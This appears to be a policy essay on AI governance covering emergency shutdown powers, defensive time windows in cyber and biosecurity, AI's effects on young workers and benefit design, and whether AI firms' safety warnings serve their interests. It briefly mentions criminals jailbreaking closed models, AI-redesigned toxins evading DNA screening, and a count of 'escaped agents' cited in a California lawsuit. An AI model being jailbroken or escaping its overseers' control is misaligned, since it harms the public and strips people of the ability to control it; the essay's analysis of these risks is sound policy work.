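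Governments have also used such powers against their critics. Turkey declared a three-month state of emergency after a failed coup in July 2016 and extended it seven times. It used decrees to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and close newspapers and broadcasters. The American record on AI is much milder, but in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law meant for wartime supply, against Anthropic in a contract dispute over the company's refusal to drop limits on military uses of Claude.

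An order to shut down a model could be abused in similar ways. GovAI warns that a government could slow research at every company except one it favoured. Officials could also suspend a model that journalists were using to search leaked documents, and say that the reasons were classified.

**Time limits.** Parliament must approve emergency regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act within seven days of receiving them. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, although ministers can issue new ones. A short limit matters particularly for AI companies, since one with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $1 billion each week that all its models were off.

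**Legislative renewal.** A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. The president would need a majority in Congress to keep emergency powers, whereas opponents now need two-thirds of both chambers to remove them. However, a majority that is frightened or loyal to the president may renew almost any emergency.

**Court review.** American judges rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they do review what the president does in response. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorise tariffs. Importers had been paying the tariffs for about a year by then, so a law allowing emergency AI shutdowns would need to require a first hearing within days.

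GovAI proposes giving citizens and civil society access to AI systems that can help them detect and challenge unlawful government uses of AI. This would do little good if the officials being challenged could switch those systems off, so an emergency law should probably require officials to show that a particular model is causing or enabling serious harm before switching it off, and to treat equally capable models alike.

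### How long defenders have

Defences that work against any attacker raise fewer of these concerns. They also suit a world where damaging AI incidents are a persistent feature of life, which *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) expects may happen.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. The first model with a new capability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it soon falls. Keeping the capability from spreading would therefore require more and more intrusive controls, and Toner would rather use the buffer to prepare.

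Defenders now have little time to prepare before open-weight models match the best closed ones. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, whose work GovAI cites, estimated the average lag at four months. Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in April 2026. If the average lag applies to hacking, which it may not, a model that anyone can download would have matched that result around August.

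Cantwell and Rounds write that organisations can take weeks or months to test and install repairs across connected systems. A bank with a good security team could finish within four months, but many hospitals could not. If a developer gave defenders access to a model 60 days before releasing it, defenders would have six months instead of four. They would lose this head start if someone stole the model, and criminals who can jailbreak a closed model don't have to wait for an open one.

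Some defences also take much longer to build than others. A company can update its screening software in weeks, but building a vaccine factory takes years. Governments have to start the slow projects before a dangerous capability appears, when the evidence that they are needed is weakest.

### Cyber defences

Early access lets defenders find flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. When Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, it let selected companies use the model on their own software and promised up to $100 million in credits to cover the cost. In Britain, two pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. These are good signs, but the number of repaired flaws doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented. Sharing a model early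 also adds risk, since each additional partner is another place from which it could leak.

Finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them, and defenders were well behind attackers even before AI models became good at hacking. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated that attackers in 2023 took an average of five days to exploit a new flaw. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix serious flaws in devices such as firewalls and remote-access systems, and fully fixed only about 54% of them.

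AI can shorten part of that delay. In a contest that ended in August 2025, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems searched real software for 70 flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. That is far less than a programmer's time would cost, but the contest did not test whether hospitals could install the repairs without breaking anything. Britain hopes to go further with defensive AI that, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*, identifies and repairs vulnerabilities at machine speed.

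Changing software quickly is also risky. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the NSA's network went down after an urgent repair in November 2026. Installing a repair on 1% of machines first and waiting an hour would catch many such mistakes with little delay. Cantwell and Rounds also want security standards for defensive agents, because an agent that can rewrite a bank's software could damage it.

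One proposal is a national contest to cut the time between discovering a critical flaw and effectively protecting against it. That time is a better measure than the number of flaws found. The weaknesses in the attacks that Britain's cyber agency described were already known, so finding more flaws alone would have achieved little.

### Biological defences

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous virus or toxin, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Free screening software exists, so most of the cost is staff time. If a company received 10,000 orders a week and the software flagged 1% of them, spending half an hour on each flagged order would take 50 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job.

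Screening has worked much less well in practice than in theory. In an experiment published in 2024, Rey Edison and colleagues at MIT sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 of them filled the order. AI can also be used to evade screening, by redesigning a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that many such designs got past existing software. After developers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers relied on computer predictions of which designs would work, and did not make the toxins.

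Screening of DNA orders has to be close to universal. If companies with 80% of the market screen their orders, an attacker can order from one of the others. A legal requirement would help, but it would also have to cover desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

Stockpiles help whether a virus comes from an AI-assisted attacker, a laboratory accident or an animal. The US Strategic National Stockpile received about $980 million in 2024, but governments tend not to refill it. After masks were handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic, it had only about 12 million N95 respirators at the start of COVID-19, when officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion masks. Reusable respirators would avoid much of this problem because they last for years. Buying one for each of 10 million essential workers would cost $400 million, assuming a price of $40 each.

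Vaccines have the best evidence behind them. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. But the first American authorisation came 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In August 2025, the US health department also ended 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to design. GovAI wants governments to spend more on medical countermeasures such as vaccines.

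For disease surveillance, Fist and colleagues recommend a sequencing programme that would cost $80 million a year, less than a tenth of the stockpile's 2024 budget. An existing programme that tests volunteers at American airports detected one COVID-19 Omicron variant 43 days before anyone else in the country reported it. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak ten days earlier means facing a quarter as many cases. The benefit is smaller for a virus that spreads for weeks before it makes anyone ill enough to visit a clinic, which is the main argument for also testing wastewater.

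After detecting a threat, a government still has to decide how to respond. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and the United States declared a national emergency nine weeks later.

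## Measures for workers and public revenue

In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. If that happened, governments would have to support many more people while collecting less tax from wages.

### Why tax and welfare systems might not cope

The US government raises most of its revenue by taxing people's earnings. In fiscal 2024, payroll taxes supplied about a third of federal revenue and the individual income tax about half, much of it on wages. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated an effective tax rate of at least 25% on labour, but only about 5% on equipment and software. If $100 billion of income moved from employees to the owners of software, the tax collected on it at those rates would fall from $25 billion to $5 billion. The real loss would probably be smaller,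 because unusually large profits are taxed more heavily than ordinary returns.

Payroll taxes fund Social Security, but general revenue pays for Medicaid and SNAP (food aid), contrary to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*, which says payroll taxes fund all three. General revenue also depends heavily on wages. Fast economic growth could make up for lost taxes on wages, so public finances are in danger mainly if revenue from those taxes falls faster than revenue from taxes on profits grows.

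Unemployment insurance is weak in a different way because it is designed for people who will soon find another job. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. A federal programme adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment passes a legal threshold, but the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago notes that it rarely starts because the thresholds are strict. Congress has therefore passed temporary extensions in every recession of the past 40 years.

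Many unemployed people receive no unemployment insurance. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, claimants must show enough earnings over a period that is generally 12 months, which excludes most graduates looking for a first job.

### What has happened to jobs so far

There is no sign yet of mass job losses. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations where a language model could do the largest share of the work.

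Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than job losses in the exposed ones. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

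Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these figures don't show that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. New employees learn partly by watching and questioning colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Analysed separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predict a fall of around five percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. When the paper analyses the two together, the effect of remote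 work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because both affect largely the same occupations (the rank correlation is 0.77). Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work, partly using data that Lambert and Schindler gave them. They also find the decline mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, a pattern that remote work doesn't obviously explain. But the two teams measure different things, and Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025.

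The timing also leaves it unclear whether AI caused the decline. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, finds from government records that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries and states over the ten quarters after the release. Hiring began to drop immediately, which is suspiciously early because few companies could have reorganised around ChatGPT within weeks. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford research institute's review, notes that with extra controls the decline in the ADP data becomes notable only in 2024, when AI was a more plausible cause.

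Unemployment figures give less support to the AI explanation. SIEPR calculates that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that it also rose among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs.

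These results can be consistent with the 19% gap, because a graduate who would once have become a programmer but now teaches adds to the gap without being unemployed. AI has plausibly contributed to a problem for young people in some occupations, but the evidence doesn't show that unemployment is starting to rise towards 20%. Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, wrote that he didn't yet see a significant effect from AI on the American labour market (Fortune, 2026).

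### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) sets out measures for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. OpenAI describes the ideas in its blueprint, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), as "intentionally early and exploratory". The blueprint proposes a wealth fund but does not specify its size or any tax rates.

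| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour data | More money for statistical agencies; reports from AI companies | Real-time measures of the labour market |
| Unemployment benefits | Longer benefits at about 10% unemployment, with an automatic trigger | More flexible benefits that start at unstated thresholds |
| Wage insurance | Now | Starts automatically |
| Retraining | Grants now for courses tied to employers | Vouchers, starting automatically |
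| New taxes | Options to study for the worst case | Options including higher taxes on capital gains and automated labour |
| Shared ownership | Investment accounts now; perhaps a public fund later | A public wealth fund |
| Direct payments | For people without benefits at about 10%; perhaps a basic income later | Rapid cash assistance; dividends from the fund |

The national unemployment rate is a poor measure of this kind of disruption. Suppose the rate rose by 15 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and stayed the same for everyone else. The national rate would rise by only three points, from June's 4.2% to 7.2%, well below Anthropic's 10%. Anthropic partly recognises this problem and wants governments to track wages, underemployment and labour force participation as well.

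### Measures that today's evidence supports

Better data would be useful whether AI or remote work is causing young workers' problems. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. But a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and layoffs are not the main problem for young workers. Measuring how much each firm uses AI, as Anthropic suggests, would be more informative because researchers could compare hiring at heavy and light users. This wouldn't settle the cause, since firms that adopt AI differ in other ways too.

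When people lose a job and take one that pays less, wage insurance pays them part of the difference. If it covered half, a worker who went from $45,000 to $37,000 would receive $4,000 a year for a limited period. The United States tried this under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers on either side of the age limit for eligibility and found that eligible people returned to work sooner. The scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Anthropic acknowledges that results in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance also does not help people who have never had a job.

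TAA's retraining has a more disputed record. A government-funded evaluation in 2012 matched participants with similar unemployed people and found that participants still earned less after four years. It put the net cost to society at roughly $54,000 per participant. Hyman (2018) compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose applications went to strict ones. It estimated that workers who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the annual gains faded. The second method probably better separates the effect of training from differences between the workers, but both studies cover mostly factory workers.

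Short courses designed with employers have done better. In several randomised trials reviewed by Katz and colleagues, these courses raised earnings by at least a tenth. The programmes screened applicants carefully, so results might be worse for a course open to everyone. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" because nobody knows which jobs AI will affect. Trade Adjustment Assistance also required proof that people had lost their jobs because of trade, and the dispute over remote work shows how hard it would be to prove the same about AI. Help for anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, would not require such proof.

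The case for repairing unemployment insurance doesn't depend on AI. Anthropic cites research showing that longer benefits in the 2008 recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. Brollo (2024) found that industrial robots hurt wages less in states with more generous benefits, possibly because people had time to find suitable jobs. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle.

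Fraud is a stronger objection to extending unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers. Congress covered them in 2020 through Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which Senator Ron Wyden wants to bring back permanently. AEI, a conservative think tank, says it and other temporary unemployment programmes lost more than $200 billion to fraud and improper payments. States should fix their identity checks and payment systems before they open the programme to more people.

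Anthropic would help jobseekers without a work record only once unemployment reached about 10%, although the evidence of harm today is clearest for young people. The tax credits it proposes for the present, for companies that retain and redeploy staff, could even hurt this group. They would protect existing employees, although the problem is weak hiring, and might leave fewer openings for newcomers. If remote work is the main cause, employers can fix much of the problem themselves by organising office days around training and mentoring, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* suggests.

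### An automatic trigger for longer benefits

A trigger would let unemployment benefits expand without waiting for Congress. Suppose that each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated the average unemployment rate over the past three months in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. If that average were at least one percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months, anyone in the country who used up 26 weeks of benefits could claim 13 more. The extension would stay open for six months. The rates below are invented.

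| What happens | Lowest average in the past year | Latest average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces office staff, who can't find similar work | 3.0% | 4.3% | Benefits extend, as intended |
| Interest rates rise; software firms lay off staff and rehire six months later | 3.0% | 4.1% | False alarm: benefits extend |
| Companies stop hiring graduates but lay off few people | 3.0% | 3.2% | Missed alarm: nothing happens |
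| AI displaces workers steadily for three years | 4.6% | 5.4% | Missed alarm: nothing happens |

The false alarm would be fairly cheap. If a million people used up their regular benefits during the six months and each drew nine more weeks at $450, the cost would be about $4 billion. The money would go to people who were out of work, whatever the cause. Congress could avoid some false alarms by requiring a bigger rise in exposed occupations than elsewhere. But that requirement would fail in a recession that AI started, if laid-off office workers spent less and shops then cut staff too.

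The graduates go unnoticed because the national survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, and someone who has never worked has no last job. A longer benefit wouldn't help them either. Congress could add a second trigger, based on young people's employment in exposed jobs, that might release temporary payments to first-time jobseekers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a monthly dashboard that tracks this employment in ADP's data. The gap widened by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026, so a four-point trigger would just have been met. But a law shouldn't rest on one private company's records, so Congress would first need official payroll data by age and occupation.

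The rule misses the steady rise because it compares unemployment only with its level over the past year. Federal extended benefits had a similar flaw after the 2008 recession. Unemployment stayed high, but some states faced losing the extra weeks of benefits because it was no longer much higher than in the previous two years. In December 2010 Congress let states add a third prior year to the comparison. A simple fix is to also extend benefits whenever unemployment in exposed occupations exceeds a set level, such as 5%, regardless of the trend.

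Any trigger also needs reliable statistics. A government shutdown stopped the October 2025 household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Statistical officials might face more pressure if their figures automatically triggered billions of dollars in spending.

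The Becker Friedman Institute's simulations suggest modest gains from making extensions of unemployment benefits automatic. Triggers that fire very early tend to extend benefits while jobs are still fairly easy to find, and Congress's improvised extensions have compared well with common proposals for automatic ones. But automatic extensions would cost almost nothing more than past practice, and they would protect workers if a divided Congress failed to act.

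### Measures that rest on forecasts

Taxes on AI use, large public funds and universal payments make sense mainly if AI permanently reduces the demand for human work. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate* that Sam Altman expects tax changes if AI does most intellectual work. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for its worst-case scenario.

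A token tax would charge companies for the tokens, or units of text, that AI models process for them. Brookings lists it among current proposals, some of which have the support of elected officials. It would raise little at first. If Americans spent $200 billion a year on AI services, a 10% tax would raise $20 billion, just over 1% of what payroll taxes raised in 2024. It would also tax a hospital that uses AI to help its doctors the same way as a company that uses AI to replace staff. Firms could avoid it by running open-weight models on their own computers, where officials would struggle to count tokens. Higher taxes on capital gains or corporate profits would be easier to administer because the government already collects these taxes, though investors can postpone capital gains tax by not selling.

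A public wealth fund would buy shares and pay citizens a dividend. Alaska has done this with oil money since 1982, and Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. A national fund that paid each of 340 million Americans $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion a year, which requires $8.5 trillion in assets if the fund pays out 4% annually. According to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*, OpenAI wants AI companies to seed the fund, but reaching $8.5 trillion would probably require taxes or decades of growth.

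Anthropic would start with individual investment accounts, like those in which the federal government already makes a first deposit for newborns. It wants to extend the accounts to adults and allow AI company shares to be held in them. Those shares might rise just as their owners lost work to AI, which would make them sensible insurance, but they would fall if investors had overestimated AI. An account that starts with $1,000 and grows by 5% a year reaches only about $2,400 after 18 years. Anthropic admits that the accounts wouldn't cushion job losses soon, and argues that this is why they should start early.

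Direct payments could begin much faster, but $1,000 a month for 260 million adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, nearly half of federal spending in 2024. In a trial that Altman helped to fund, Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group that received $50 a month. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, argues that such effects are generally limited and matter less if jobs become permanently scarce. *The American Rescue Plan and the Future of the Safety Net* points out that the payments would also fall far short of a middle-income salary, but it still calls for a federal payment system that can send money quickly. A government could build that system now and use it in any recession.

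## Whose interests the warnings serve

Anthropic and OpenAI proposed many of the measures described above, and both sell the technology the measures would restrict. Critics ask what the companies gain by calling their own products dangerous, and they make four accusations that each need different evidence.

| Accusation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Sales, share prices or recruitment benefit from alarming statements | Companies publicise failures that put customers off |
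| Warnings win rules that burden rivals | A company asks for rules that cost its competitors more than itself | The rules spare small competitors, or cost the company most |
| Warnings draw attention from present harms | Public concern, hearings or money shift from present harms to future ones | Concern about future harms grows and concern about present ones doesn't fall |
| Warnings enlarge the power or funding of a movement or a state | People who warn gain jobs, grants or authority that depend on alarm | They propose rules that unconnected people could administer |

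A company could be guilty of only one of these charges. For example, it might profit from a reputation for caution while asking for rules that hurt only itself.

### The theory of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to suit their own interests. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that this is the normal result of regulation, and that industries want regulation because it can keep out newcomers and weaken substitutes. Using data from the 1930s, he found that American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railways competed less with trucking.

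Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule makes 100 million customers each pay an extra $10 a year, split equally among five companies. Each company gains $200 million a year and can afford many lobbyists, but no customer would spend more than $10 a year to fight the rule.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption. An honest official who hears mostly from five companies may come to share their view of what is practical.

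In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how sincere and self-interested people can support the same law. In his example, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Yandle's theory doesn't imply that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol, but it suggests looking at the details of a law, because bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales but don't want people to stop drinking.

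Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win. He also wrote that people who are paid salaries or grants to spread alarm about AI are probably bootleggers.

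### Whether alarm sells AI

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of AI doom and utopia both serve as marketing, since both imply that the product is immensely powerful.

Amodei provides some evidence that warnings bring commercial benefits. He writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this reputation is worth a lot of money. Zvi suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's caution because they want the job, which would make the reputation look more valuable than it is.

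But companies also publicise failures that make poor advertising. OpenAI gave California the count of escaped agents that the state used in its lawsuit. If the warnings are advertising, they are working badly on the public, though businesses and investors may react differently. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* cites an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, and reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centers.

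Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 was the first chance to see investors react. The prices below come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* and WPXI. The price for 27 November is the 30 November close minus that day's gain.

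| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November | Opening trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November | First close | $97.17 |
| 24 November | First close below the offer price | $81.91 |
| 27 November | Last close before Amodei announced the training delay | $91.88 |
| 30 November | Close on the day of the announcement | $106.45 |

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The Straits Times' valuation implies that the company has about 18 billion shares, so its market value grew by roughly $260 billion. A cynic could conclude that investors rewarded a display of caution.

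One day's trading is poor evidence for that. The shares had already risen 12% in the three days before the announcement, during a volatile first fortnight. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that they were up roughly 7% when the market opened, so more than half of the day's gain came later. She also reports weekend rumours, which Anthropic has not confirmed, that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have been anticipating purchases by index funds. Anthropic had told them in October that it had delayed this training by more than a month, so part of the announcement wasn't news.

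The rise weakens the claim that the delay was a sacrifice. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly". They may cost Anthropic revenue, but the rise had made its shareholders, including Amodei, richer by that evening. He and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, missed part of the gain because each had sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after the company went public.

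Anthropic's prospectus also mentions "existential risks to humanity", according to Mint. This shows little about the company's sincerity, because investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can.

### Who would pay for the rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, spares companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its requirements.

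Start-ups would therefore pay little under the laws that Anthropic has backed, but a mid-sized challenger might pay a lot relative to its sales. The Straits Times put Anthropic's value at about 40 times its sales over the past year, which implies sales of about $37 billion. If audits and reports cost each covered company $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.13% of its sales on them, while a company with $500 million in sales would spend 10%.

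Well-meant rules have helped large companies before. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that in the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Google gained share relative to its competitors. A rule can have this effect without anyone intending it, which is one reason a company's sincerity is a poor guide to who will benefit from a rule.

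Hot Air, a conservative website, quotes a complaint that Anthropic's draft bill covers models trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. That threshold alone would cover many smaller developers. But Anthropic's June framework exempted companies with low revenue and research spending, so the complaint is fair only if the draft dropped that exemption.

Hot Air also reproduces two contradictory social media posts. One accuses Amodei of slowing his competitors so that Anthropic can stay ahead, and the other accuses him of making them wait so that Anthropic can catch up. Because the accusation can be made whether Anthropic is ahead or behind, it is a weak test of whether the warnings serve the company's interests.

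The proposed waiting period would most slow down the company whose research gains most from its new models. In the earlier example, a company whose new model made research 1.5 times as fast lost 20 days to a 60-day wait. A rival whose new model made research only 1.1 times as fast would lose between five and six days. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic gets a lot of help from AI, so the rule could well hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt some of its competitors.

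The suspicion of self-interest is more convincing where Amodei's proposals affect China. According to Hot Air, he wants to restrict the American companies and then shut foreign models out of the market. His outline doesn't propose that, but Anthropic has warned investors that cheaper open-weight models could force its prices down, and many of those models are Chinese. Tighter limits on chip sales to China, which Amodei supports, would slow some of these competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells the chips. Each company would probably hold its position whether or not the controls made anyone safer, so lawmakers should give little weight to either one's opinion.

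### What the companies lobby for

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies influencing which subjects policymakers discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten said that companies influence academic research, for instance through funding. These opinions come from a small group and predate the events of 2026, but they suggest a different danger from the one Sacks described.

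Anthropic's October draft bill included only a narrow power to block models. Such a law would have done little to hurt competitors, which was Sacks's worry, but it would have protected Anthropic from a strict regulator, which was the experts' worry.

Lobbying records are less informative because they list topics but seldom positions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Nvidia spent $2.2 million on federal lobbying between July and September, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million. Each figure was a company record. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic's spending was about 0.02% of its sales.

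Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI sought antitrust protection for competitors that share information. This request deserves more scrutiny than the lobbying totals. Companies may need the protection to warn one another about a dangerous flaw. But competitors who can legally discuss release dates could also agree to keep prices up, and a newcomer outside the agreement would have no say.

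Two networks of political groups, both with money from the technology industry, spent heavily on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. This doesn't support the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which campaigns for regulation, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", quoted in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

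| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Named donors include | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife ($25 million); Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each in 2025) | Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

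NDTV Profit gives the spending and results, though Public First's total is self-reported. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) report the donations. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC count, limited to spending on federal candidates up to 20 October, of about $34 million from Leading the Future and $39 million from groups that want stronger safeguards. The side that issues the warnings spent slightly more in both sets of figures.

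The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary by 35% to 39%. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million.

Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it goes towards elections. This condition may not change much, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up other money for campaigns. Both networks can also spend through groups that don't have to name their donors, so the public record is incomplete.

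### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

Bender and Hanna argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that talk of human extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and fake pornography. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that companies use the prospect of human-level AI to end arguments about other issues. In its view, labour rights, privacy and competition policy seem able to wait if such a system is about to cure cancer or destroy the world.

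*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. One step is the claim that talk of extinction causes hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if fear attracted investment, the money wouldn't necessarily reduce work on present harms.

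Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument's claim about public opinion in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

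This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that frightened readers forget about bias and misinformation. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. People can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a committee has time for a limited number of hearings, so hearings on one can displace hearings on the other. A direct test would track hearings, grants and enforcement staff over several years.

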